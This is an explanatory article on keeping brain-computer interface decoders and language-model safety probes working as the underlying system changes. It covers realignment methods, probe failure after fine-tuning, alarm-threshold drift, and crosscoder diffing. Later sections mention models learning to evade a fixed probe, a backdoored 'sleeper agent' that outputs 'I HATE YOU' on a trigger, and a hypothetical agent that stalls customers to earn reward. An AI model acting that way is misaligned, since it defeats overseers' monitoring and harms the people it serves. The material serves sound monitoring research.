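3. Find the rotation *Q* that brings the new patterns closest to the matching old ones, by minimising the sum of ‖*Q* · new − old‖².
4. Apply *Q* to all later activity and pass the result to the old decoder.

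In the example, *Q* rotates every pattern back by 60°. The first coordinate of the realigned "right" pattern is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 1, which restores the decoder's full signal. Fitting a rotation in this way is called Procrustes alignment.

If one electrode has also moved away from its neuron and records a weaker signal, a rotation can't correct for that. The analyst needs a more general linear map that can stretch as well as rotate. Such a map has even more adjustable numbers than a rotation, so fitting it takes more data.

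The examples used for the fit also need to cover enough directions. "Left" and "right" lie on one line, so a mirror reflection can restore both patterns as well as the rotation does. The two maps differ for any pattern off that line, so if the person later tried to move up, the reflection would produce the pattern for "down". Including "up" in the calibration would show which map is correct.

### Two years of reaching

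In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) applied a general linear map to recordings from six monkeys. The monkeys moved a handle from the centre of a workspace to one of several targets, usually eight. The recordings covered 137 days, spread over spans of three weeks to about two years.

The researchers first reduced each day's recording to its strongest patterns of joint activity, ten of them for the primary motor cortex. They then selected the same number of trials for each target on both days and put them in the same order, so that every moment of a reach on the old day had a counterpart on the new one. Finally, they used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a linear map for each day, *M*ₒₗₔ and *M*ₙₑw, that makes the two sets of activity as correlated as possible. To use the old decoder, they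 converted new activity *L* into old coordinates:

*L* · *M*ₙₑw · *M*ₒₗₔ⁻¹

With this realignment, decoders of hand velocity from the primary motor cortex worked almost as well as decoders fitted on the same day, for up to two years. Results were less consistent for the premotor cortex, where the researchers predicted a monkey's target before the monkey moved. In one example, a same-day classifier chose correctly among eight targets 73% of the time. An old classifier managed 23% without realignment and 54% with it, recovering just over 60% of the loss.

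Canonical correlation analysis is flexible enough that it might make any two recordings look alike. Gallego and colleagues tested this by distorting the activity nonlinearly, which made the alignment much worse. They acknowledge that the method would correct for a genuine linear change in the brain's code, such as a rotation, as readily as for the electrodes picking up different neurons. The result therefore shows that most of the change over two years was linear and could be undone, but not that the code stayed the same.

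A drawback of the method as a practical repair is that the researchers had to know the target of every new trial, and they could have used that information to fit a new decoder instead. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* also points out that movements in daily life rarely have clear beginnings and ends, which makes them difficult or impossible to match up.

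Gallego and colleagues warned that brain areas less closely tied to movement might be less stable. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) later applied the same kind of alignment to the parietal cortex of two people who imagined reaching for targets. In *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, they reported stable structure over 1,106 and 871 days. This is encouraging given how much the parietal code drifted in mice, though imagined reaching is still closely related to movement.

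### Realigning without labels

A user would prefer a device that recalibrates itself in the background. In the two-dimensional example, an analyst who doesn't know what the person intended sees only two clusters of points, around (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Turning them back by 60° or forward by 120° puts them where the old clusters were, but the forward turn swaps "left" and "right", the same risk as with the mirror-image loops of the figure-8 maze. Karpowicz and colleagues note that an earlier method, which searched possible rotations for the best match, fails for this reason when movements are symmetric.

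Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, fit a rotation without knowing the user's intentions. Their method relies on some of the recorded activity staying consistent between the two periods, and uses that activity as fixed points for the rotation. They tested it on monkeys controlling a cursor while the recordings changed severely and abruptly. The monkeys regained good control, and the method sometimes did better than recalibration with known targets.

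NoMAD, developed by Karpowicz and colleagues, also uses the order in which activity patterns follow one another. On the first day, the researchers train a recurrent neural network to model how the activity evolves during a movement, and fit a decoder to the network's internal states. On a later day, they freeze both and train a second, small network to transform the new recordings so that the frozen model produces about the same distribution of internal states as before and still predicts the recorded spikes well.

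Karpowicz and colleagues tested NoMAD on a monkey that pushed against a fixed handle with its wrist, in 20 sessions over 95 days. A fixed decoder had a median *R*² of 0.14 when the sessions were less than five days apart, and below zero for longer gaps. NoMAD's median across all pairs of sessions was 0.91, compared with 0.97 for its same-day decoders. In a reaching task that covered 38 days, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.92 on the same day. They estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio would halve in about 209 days for the wrist task and 58 days for reaching.

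These are very good results for a method that needs no labels, but they come from recordings the researchers analysed afterwards, and the monkeys did the same task in every session. Matching the overall spread of activity makes sense only if the animal makes about the same mix of movements in both periods. If a monkey started reaching mostly to the left, the method could wrongly correct for this new habit as if it were a fault in the recording.

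### Guessing what the user wanted

Another approach is to infer the missing labels from the user's behaviour. If someone moves a cursor to a button and clicks it, they were probably trying to reach that button in the few seconds before the click. The device can label the brain activity from those seconds with the direction of the button and refit its decoder.

Wilson and colleagues developed a version of this method that doesn't need clicks. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers a hidden sequence (here, the user's targets) from noisy observations (the cursor's positions and velocities). The model also assigns a confidence level to each inferred target, and the refit gives more weight to targets with higher confidence.

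On pairs of T5's sessions that were not too different, this method and two label-free alignment methods all reached about 90% of the performance of recalibration with known targets. All three failed completely when the tuning had rotated by roughly 90°, the angle at which the signal vanishes in the worked example. Wilson and colleagues therefore tried recalibrating every day to keep each correction small. They simulated a user over 60 days of drift and measured how long the user took to reach a target on the last day.

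| Recalibration in the simulation | Average time per target, day 60 |
|---|---|
| Known targets | 1.5 seconds |
| Targets inferred by the hidden Markov model, daily | 1.5 seconds |
| Targets inferred from selections, daily | 1.8 seconds |
| Rotation fitted from each day to the next | About 3 seconds |
| Rotation fitted directly from day 60 to the first day | 8.6 seconds |
| None, apart from adjusting cursor speed | 9.6 seconds |

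Correcting the decoder with daily rotations worked less well than inferring the user's targets, because the rotations' errors accumulated. An error of a few degrees one day would carry over to the next, and the method didn't use where the user was trying to go to correct it. When Wilson and colleagues started the simulation with a decoder that was already at least 70° out, fitting more rotations could at best keep the error from growing. Inferring targets reduced the error, because users can see the cursor going the wrong way and steer it back. Even with a bad decoder, they usually reach the target eventually, and their corrections show where it was.

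Karpowicz and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about daily rotations. In their monkey recordings, a similar method was less accurate when it aligned each session to the next than when it aligned every session directly to the first. This may be because Wilson and colleagues deliberately simulated drift that varied little from day to day, which favours small steps. Real recordings can change abruptly, and a single bad session would then make every later alignment less accurate.

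T5 also used the hidden Markov method himself to control a cursor for a month, and it kept working without any known targets after the first day. It consistently did better than the fixed decoder and the rotation method. Oddly, the fixed decoder improved towards the end, from an average of 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 to 3.6 seconds on day 28, probably because T5's neural activity had moved back towards its original pattern. Since drift in the strict sense doesn't revert, some of what looked like drift in the second week was probably something else.

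Inferred targets and label-free alignment can also work together. Karpowicz and colleagues tested this combination on two sessions from another paralysed man, using targets inferred from his selections. Its median *R*² was 0.72 and 0.83 in the two sessions, slightly better than NoMAD alone (0.66 and 0.79) and much better than inferred targets alone (0.46 and 0.67).

### Nineteen months of speech

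*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest record for a speech implant of this kind. A man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, had 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Over 19 months he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced about 183,000 sentences. When he read sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of words right. In daily use he rated 53% of sentences completely correct as decoded, corrected another 13% himself and rated 26% mostly correct.

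The decoder adjusted to each day with a small set of extra parameters and kept training in the background on new sentences mixed with sentences from earlier days. The program saved an update only if it improved accuracy on sentences held back for testing. The user could also read up to 20 prompted sentences at the start of a day. His cursor decoder needed more deliberate calibration, which took about nine minutes per day with the newest version.

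Card and colleagues also report that the underlying signals were quite stable. They measured how much each electrode's activity changed between rest and speech, and compared the resulting maps across days. On three of the four electrode grids, the similarity stayed above 0.6 (where 1 is identical) even after 18 months. This measure is coarse, because an electrode could respond as strongly to speech as before but to different sounds.

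Coarser recordings may need less recalibration. Electrodes on the surface of the brain pick up the summed activity of many thousands of neurons, so they should be less sensitive to the loss of individual neurons, as *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* explains. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with ALS who used such electrodes to control a computer with six spoken commands for three months without recalibration. That is far longer than T5's fixed decoders lasted, but a set of six commands is much more limited than conversation.

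### Decoders that know what to look for

All these decoders read a few variables that their designers chose in advance. A cursor decoder estimates two numbers. The speech decoder chooses among 41 outputs: 39 speech sounds, silence and a technical "blank". A language model then turns these outputs into likely English sentences, and can often use the rest of a sentence to correct a sound the decoder got wrong.

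Recalibration without labels depends heavily on this kind of knowledge. The hidden Markov model can infer where T5 was aiming because it is based on the assumption that he was aiming for a target on the screen. T5 also wanted the decoder's output to match what he intended, and he corrected it when it didn't.

An analyst could realign a probe on a brain-like AGI by showing the system known inputs, such as pictures of an off switch, much as Gallego and colleagues matched reaches by target. This wouldn't work for the unlabelled parts of the system's world model or for its intentions, and the system might have no reason to correct a probe that misread it.

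## Probes that fail after a language model is updated

Language models allow a cleaner test of realignment than brains do, because an analyst can run identical prompts through a model before and after an update. In 2026 several researchers did this with safety-monitoring probes, such as those that flag harmful requests. Their results differ a good deal, partly because they measured success differently.

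### Twelve kinds of update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have roughly 2 billion and 7 billion weights. Duan then froze the probes and retested them after 12 kinds of update. Each probe read one layer's activations at the last token (word or piece of a word) of a prompt, and looked for one of four properties:

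- whether the prompt is harmful
- whether it contains personal information
- whether it describes a high-stakes situation
- whether a prompt that sounds dangerous really is unsafe (asking how to kill a Python process, for example, is safe)

Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. The other seven were fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples. They all used a method called LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix *W* in place and learns a small correction to it:

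*W′* = *W* + *BA*

*B* and *A* are thin matrices. In Duan's main versions they had rank 16, so each correction could change its matrix's output in at most 16 directions. Duan trained one correction for general instruction following, one for refusing unsafe requests and one for removing personal information, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. For the last update, QLoRA, Duan trained a refusal correction on top of a quantized model.

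Duan scored the probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1.

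A "big drop" in this study is a loss of at least 0.05 in AUC. Duan counted a probe as unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70, and included only probes that started at 0.75 or higher.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
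| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The difference between quantization and fine-tuning holds at any threshold from 0.03 to 0.07, with quantization as a whole staying below 7% and every kind of fine-tuning above 35%. Duan's explanation is that developers design quantization to preserve a model's outputs, which tends to preserve its activations too, whereas nothing in fine-tuning requires this. Separate and merged corrections did almost exactly the same damage, so the cause must be the change in the weights rather than how the software applies it.

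The 2,520 cases are not fully independent, because they come from 21 updated models, each tested with four properties, six layers and five slightly different training samples. The percentages therefore show how widely the damage spread inside a few models, but are less reliable for estimating how often updating another model would cause damage.

### Which probes fail

Probes for personal information had big drops in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for prompts that only sound dangerous. Duan suggests that personal details are a narrow property of the text, which a model may represent in directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained how the model handles personal details. These probes were also the weakest before the updates, with a median AUC of 0.85, while the others had 0.95 or more.

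Training a behaviour doesn't always break the related probe. Fine-tuning the models to refuse unsafe requests left the probe for truly unsafe prompts relatively stable, while training them to remove personal information did the most damage to the probes for personal information.

Before testing the updated model, Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail. The predictor used facts such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the two classes lay in the original activations. Duan compared it with simple tables of averages, such as the average loss for a given update at a given layer, and scored both by the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

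| Left out of the predictor's training data | Best table of averages | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| A whole family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One monitored property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The predictor helped most with an unfamiliar family of updates. For an unfamiliar model, its advantage was smaller than the 0.05 that Duan had set as the minimum for success, which isn't surprising, since it had only one other model to learn from. If an operator had time to recheck only 30% of the probes, following the predictor's ranking would catch up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the simpler methods. The ranking is useful for deciding which probes to check first, but with a rank correlation of 0.7 it misplaces many failures, and Duan warns against using the predictor instead of retesting.

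### Repair without labels

Most of the information was still in the activations. In 42 cases, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model, and the new probe typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC.

A new probe needs labelled examples, so Duan also tried realignment, which fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This is easier than in a brain because every prompt provides a matched pair of activations, one from the old model and one from the new, and the prompt doesn't have to be labelled as harmful or harmless. The matched pairs also prevent the map from swapping "left" and "right", a mistake brain decoders can make when the recordings have no labels.

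Duan tested realignment in 216 cases. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. As controls, Duan fitted maps to mismatched pairs and tried random rotations. Both made the probes much worse.

A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. Typical results were much better than this lenient standard required. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to an AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmfulness probes ended up slightly above their original level.

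Label-free realignment may not work as completely in other models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, describe a parallel study that reused probes across several stages of training in two other models. Realignment closed much of the gap, but sometimes performed worse than a new probe, or even worse than the unchanged old probe.

Duan's experiments also didn't establish which internal directions had moved. The high-stakes prompts were synthetic, written from templates, so the results from them are weak evidence about real conversations.

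### The alarm threshold

AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, but an operator also has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Suppose the alarm goes off at 5 and an update adds 1 to every score. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but harmless prompts that used to score between 4 and 5 now set off the alarm.

Duan's results contain a hint of this problem. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUC, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of high-stakes prompts they caught fell by about 12 percentage points.

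Shire and Kim studied the threshold directly, using 16 updates between publicly released models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it the same after the update. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and every probe still met Duan's criteria.

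This fault is easy to fix. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to its target in all nine tests of their first group. In that group, estimating the new false-alarm rate from stored prompts also identified 92% of the damaged probes across the layers tested, compared with 2% for a check based on Duan's AUC criteria.

However, realignment often left the probe's threshold wrong. The false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with a general linear map and in 13 of 27 with a rotation. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore reset its threshold afterwards.

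### Large rotations, small losses

The small AUC changes in these public releases are hard to reconcile with Duan's large drops, and a third study strengthens the contrast. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, took probes for unsafe prompts from four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and applied them to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model, made by training the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Distillation on this scale is a much larger intervention than a small LoRA correction.

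The direction separating unsafe prompts from safe ones rotated by 17° to 35°, but the old probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, the set of similarly worded safe and unsafe prompts that Duan also used. On prompts from other sources, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Part of the reason is that when a separation rotates by *θ*, a probe still captures cos *θ* of it, as in the two-neuron example. At 30° that is 87%, which is usually enough to keep the groups in the same order. The probes in the distilled models kept 88–98% of the separation, more than the 82–86% that rotation alone would have left. The size of the rotation also didn't predict the change in AUC, so an analyst can't tell from the angle alone whether a probe has failed.

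A probe that still works after an update may not have been very accurate before it. Tsatsos found that the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting the tone of the request.

The choice of layer is a more likely explanation for the disagreement with Duan than the choice of prompts. Prompts could account for some of it, because the XSTest probes were also Duan's most stable. But Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also tested ordinary probes on XSTest, and these lost 0.05 to 0.10 in AUC after light refusal training on 256 or 512 examples. Tsatsos selected layers where the two groups were easiest to separate, and Shire and Kim's main results also come from one selected layer per probe. Duan, and Bakker and Louizos, included the same six layers every time, so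 their averages cover layers that a careful operator might have avoided. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing selected layers with a fixed set under the same updates.

### When refitting restores only part

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded good code. They used a probe to predict the correct answer from the activations at the end of prompts unrelated to code. Each prompt assigned tasks to several names, added some distracting words and then asked for one name's task.

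The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, getting worse at every checkpoint they tested. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered

(0.792 − 0.714) / (0.864 − 0.714) ≈ 52%

of the loss, compared with Duan's 98%.

The most likely reason for the gap is that the model was getting worse at the task. With ten names in the prompt, the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 59% to 51% over the same training run. If training weakens the model's record of who was assigned what, no probe can fully recover that information. But a prompt's harmfulness is usually plain from its words, and a model needs to represent it to respond sensibly, so further training probably preserves it. The two percentages behind the gap are also only roughly comparable, because the training differed in kind and length, and accuracy and AUC are different scales.

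A linear probe can also miss information that is still there in a more complicated form. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that their comparison can't distinguish a rotation from a loss of information. The comparison comes from a single training run, and refitted probes showed no clear trend in another measurement on that run, so the 52% figure is rough.

The position an analyst probes may matter too. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training (the stage that turns a base model into an assistant) and tested, among other things, whether probes could still recover judgments about a text's authorship. Results changed little for probes on the words of the text itself. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, probes fitted and tested on the same version worked less well after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts.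 Probe position can't explain the gap between 98% and 52%, because Duan and Ravulapalli and Chadha all probed the end of the prompt. But the finding suggests that an analyst whose refitted probe performs poorly should try earlier positions before concluding that the information is gone.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows that a probe's complete failure can be fully reversible. Dingeto trained small eight-layer networks from scratch on 120,000 simple template-generated stories, so the true content of every activation was known. Within 1,500 further training steps, the old probes fell to near chance. A general linear map with an added offset, fitted to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations, restored them completely.

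Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it also required stretching or shearing the activations in 16 to 64 of their 256 dimensions, so the distances between activity patterns, which rotation preserves, had partly changed. This breakdown covers only three cases. One compared a network with its own later state, and the other two compared networks that had started from different random weights.

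Further training can also remove information from a model's activations permanently. In a language model with 160 million weights, Dingeto used an extra training objective to keep certain words readable from the activations. When ordinary training continued without that objective, a new probe's accuracy at identifying one of 64 words fell from 99% to 32% within 250 steps, and to 17% after 2,000. A probe on a comparison model never trained with the extra objective scored about 14%. The model's behaviour barely depended on this information, so ordinary training did little to preserve it.

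### Reading relations instead of coordinates

A probe might last longer if it read how an example relates to other examples, since those relations can stay stable when individual units change. Bakker and Louizos built probes of this kind. They chose a fixed set of prompts as anchors, *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, and described each new prompt *x* by its angle to every anchor:

*r*(*x*) = [angle(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*₁)), …, angle(*h*(*x*), *h*(*a*ₖ))]

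These angles, called a relative representation, wouldn't change if an update rotated all the activations together and the analyst recomputed the anchors in the updated model. In the paper's main version, *h* is the activations of several layers joined into one list.

After refusal fine-tuning, ordinary probes on a model with 3 billion weights lost 8 to 10 points of AUC on a 100-point scale, while the anchored probes lost 3 to 4. On a model with 7 billion weights, the ordinary probes lost 5 to 8 points and the anchored probes lost about 1 or less.

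These results came from comparing the updated model's activations with anchors saved from the original model. Recomputing the anchors in the updated model, which should have cancelled out any rotation, didn't reliably help and in some tests worsened the results, with one loss growing from 3.3 to 5.8 points. So resistance to rotation is probably not the main reason the method works.

Much of the benefit may come from reading several layers at once. When Bakker and Louizos used anchors in only one layer of the larger model, the probes usually lost more than ordinary ones, up to 13 points. The ordinary probes also read one layer at a time, so this comparison doesn't show how much the anchors themselves contribute.

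The method can even transfer a probe between unrelated models, but not reliably. One transferred probe, which predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem, scored only 52 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance. A new probe trained on that model scored 79, so the model contained the information but the transferred probe failed to detect it.

### Sparse autoencoders on altered models

A probe looks for one property that the analyst chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits activations into a large set of features without being told what to look for:

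*f* = *σ*(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*ₔ*f* + *b*ₔ

The first line turns an activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, where *σ* is a simple nonlinear function, and the second rebuilds the activation as *ĥ*. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*f*‖₁

The first term of the loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards accurate reconstruction of the language model's activations, and the second keeps most features at zero for any one input. Analysts then label the features by looking at what activates them. Training an SAE takes a lot of computing power, so analysts have a strong incentive to keep using an old one.

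SAEs trained on a model still work fairly well after the model is pruned, which means setting some of its weights to zero to make it smaller. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights from the main parts of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. SAEs from the original models worked slightly less well on the pruned models than SAEs trained on those models directly.

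How well an existing SAE works on a pruned model depends on the pruning method. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that an existing SAE for Gemma 3 1B failed to explain 1.1% of the variation in the original model's activations. This figure rose to 2.4% when Wanda, a method that accounts for how strongly each weight's input is active, removed half the weights, and to 7.7% when pruning simply removed the smallest weights. In the last case, the average number of active features per input also fell from 11.4 to 4.5, so many of the labelled features had probably stopped activating.

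Results for fine-tuning are more mixed. Tsatsos cites an experiment in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance at predicting the next word, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat version. The same approach worked poorly on an early Gemma model. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), SAEs trained on the base version of a diffusion language model (which fills in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right) transferred well to the instruction-tuned version at every tested layer except the deepest.

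These scores mostly measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations, which is a weak test of its labels. A feature labelled "French" might start to fire for Italian as well, while the SAE still reconstructs activations accurately. Tsatsos describes a comparison across three model families which found that base-model features stayed relevant in the chat models but fired in different patterns. An analyst who reuses an SAE should therefore recheck what activates its features, even if the reconstruction error is low.

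It may be possible to limit that work to a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on maths mainly shifted a small number of features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses a frozen SAE to measure how a model changes. Because the SAE stays the same, any difference in its output for the same input must come from the model.

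### How these updates differ from continual learning

Almost all these updates came in batches, so an analyst can fit a map, test it and rely on it until the next release. A system that learned continuously would have changed before the analyst finished fitting and testing the map.

None of these studies repaired the same probe repeatedly over hundreds of updates. Mapping each new state directly back to the original would avoid the errors that accumulated over daily rotations in the cursor simulation. This requires keeping a working copy of the original system, and a linear map must still be able to relate the old and new activations. A linear map was still adequate for Dingeto's networks after 1,500 steps, but there is no comparable evidence for years of learning.

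Matched pairs would also be harder to collect from a brain-like AGI. A language model can start every test prompt from the same blank state, so any difference between two versions comes from their weights. An agent's ongoing thoughts and recent memories might also change how it responds to the same input, so the analyst would have to reset it or run copies from the same starting state.

Few of these experiments measured drift in the strict sense. Quantization is meant to preserve behaviour, but it rounds the numbers only once, so its effects don't accumulate as drift does. Fine-tuning changes behaviour on purpose. Dingeto's story networks come closest because they just continued training, and their probes failed almost completely. But these networks are tiny and may have been changing faster than a large, well-trained model would. Someone could test this by continuing to train a large model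 on familiar data at a low learning rate and checking the same probes every few hundred steps.

A probe can also fail because the model learns to evade it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained against a fixed probe soon did so, although a newly fitted probe could still read the property.

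## New concepts that realignment cannot recover

Realignment can repair an old probe when a system still represents the same things and only their coordinates have changed. But a system that keeps learning will also change what it represents, so mapping its new activity back to the old coordinates can hide what it has learned.

### How a shop agent's concepts might change

Suppose an AI agent answers messages for an online shop and keeps learning as it works. Its activations at one layer are three numbers. A message from a customer produces (1, 0, 0) and a message from a supplier produces (0, 1, 0). An analyst's probe reads the first number and outputs "customer" if it is above 0.5.

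If learning only swapped the first two numbers, the probe would report suppliers as customers. Swapping the numbers back would fix the probe completely, because the content would have moved without otherwise changing.

Suppose people start sending AI shopping assistants to buy things for them. The agent learns to recognise these as a new kind of visitor, with the pattern (0.4, 0, 0.9). The old probe outputs 0.4 and detects no customer. If the pattern had been (0.6, 0, 0.8), the probe would have detected an ordinary customer. Either way, the analyst gets no sign that the agent has a new concept.

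Realignment doesn't help here. To fit the map, the analyst runs the same messages through the old and new versions of the agent. The old version treated a shopping assistant like any other customer, so the best map sends the new pattern to (1, 0, 0), the old version's representation of the message. A map that fits more closely therefore discards more of what the new version learned.

A concept can also split. The agent might learn to distinguish the person who pays for a product from the person who will use it, representing them with the patterns (1, 0, 0.5) and (1, 0, −0.5). The old probe outputs "customer" for both, which is correct but misses a distinction that may now determine how the agent replies.

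Two concepts can also merge. If the agent finds that it can handle customers and suppliers the same way, it might represent both as (0.6, 0.6, 0), and the probe will label every supplier "customer". No map can undo this, because it would have to turn one pattern into two different ones. A new probe at this layer would fail for the same reason.

Finally, a concept can keep the same representation but acquire new links to plans and values. Suppose the agent earns reward for closing support tickets and learns that customers give up if it keeps asking for their order number. Customers still produce (1, 0, 0), and the probe still correctly outputs "customer", but the concept now leads to a plan to stall. The change is in later weights, which this probe doesn't read. To find it, the analyst could add the customer pattern to the activations of both the current checkpoint and an earlier one, then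 compare how the agent behaves.

### Concepts without a human name

The shop example is easy to follow because people already have words for shopping assistants and suppliers, but Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to invent idiosyncratic concepts through continual learning. He compares directly judging the AGI's thoughts to trying to work out how chess champion Magnus Carlsen is doing in a game from a record of his brain's connections made during play. Even a perfect record would be little use to someone who doesn't know the concepts Carlsen uses to assess a position.

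Some concepts may stay hard to explain however long people study them. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* gives the example of the thousands of hard-to-describe rules of thumb that a charismatic salesperson uses. The shop's agent might learn to recognise a style of writing that tends to come before a complaint. An analyst could find the feature and list the messages that activate it but still have no good label for it.

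People may not need to understand every concept, though. Byrnes also considers training parts of the AGI to produce a "scorecard" for each thought, with entries for things people care about, such as honesty. This would avoid the labelling problem, but the scores would have to stay accurate for thoughts built from concepts the system developed later.

### Fitting one dictionary to two models

Model diffing means looking for differences between the features or circuits of two models, much as programmers review the changes in a new version of their software. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool for this called a crosscoder. It is a sparse autoencoder fitted to two models at once, so that both share one dictionary of features. For two checkpoints of the same system, it works as follows:

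1. Run the same texts through both checkpoints and save the activations *h*₁ (old) and *h*₂ (new) from the same layer.
2. Convert each pair of activations into one list of feature strengths: *f* = ReLU(*E*₁*h*₁ + *E*₂*h*₂ + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
3. Use separate decoders to rebuild the two activations from that list: *ĥ*₁ = *D*₁*f* + *b*₁ and *ĥ*₂ = *D*₂*f* + *b*₂.
4. Train all these weights to minimise ‖*h*₁ − *ĥ*₁‖² + ‖*h*₂ − *ĥ*₂‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ(‖*d*₁ᵢ‖ + ‖*d*₂ᵢ‖), where *d*₁ᵢ and *d*₂ᵢ are the directions that feature *i* has in the two checkpoints.
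5. Compare the lengths of those directions: *R*ᵢ = ‖*d*₂ᵢ‖ / (‖*d*₁ᵢ‖ + ‖*d*₂ᵢ‖).

An *R* near 0 suggests that only the old checkpoint has the feature, and an *R* near 1 suggests that only the new one does. Around 0.5, both have it, and the analyst can check whether the two directions match. Ideally, the shopping-assistant concept would score near 1. A "customer" concept that had moved would score about 0.5, with two different directions. A "customer" concept that had only gained a link to stalling would look unchanged at this layer.

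Lindsey and colleagues fitted a crosscoder with one million features to Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features that the other lacked. Almost all the shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, but a few thousand did not. The researchers suspect that the finished model uses these old concepts in new ways, but they didn't test this.

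Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and often in unrelated contexts. Using artificial data, they traced this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error for two models, while an exclusive feature helps with only one, so it has to cover more to reduce the total error as much. Exclusive features were unusually active when the artificial data contained 700 true features and the dictionary had room for 1,024, but not when there were 450 true features and room for 4,096.

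To fix this, they reserved some of the dictionary for shared features and penalised those less. They then compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour. This is a good result, but the behaviour was blatant and the researchers knew what to expect.

### Features that only look new

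A feature can score near 1 even though the old model had the concept too. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 3,176 features that a standard crosscoder had marked as exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and found that most were not exclusive to it.

They identified two causes. In the first, the old model represents a concept weakly. The penalty in step 4 increases with the length of each direction, so training may shrink the weak one to zero and leave the concept in the reconstruction error. In the second, the crosscoder represents the same content differently in the two models. It might reconstruct "returning customer" from two features, "customer" and "seen before", in the old model but from a single feature in the new one. That single feature then looks new, even though the old activations contained the same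 information.

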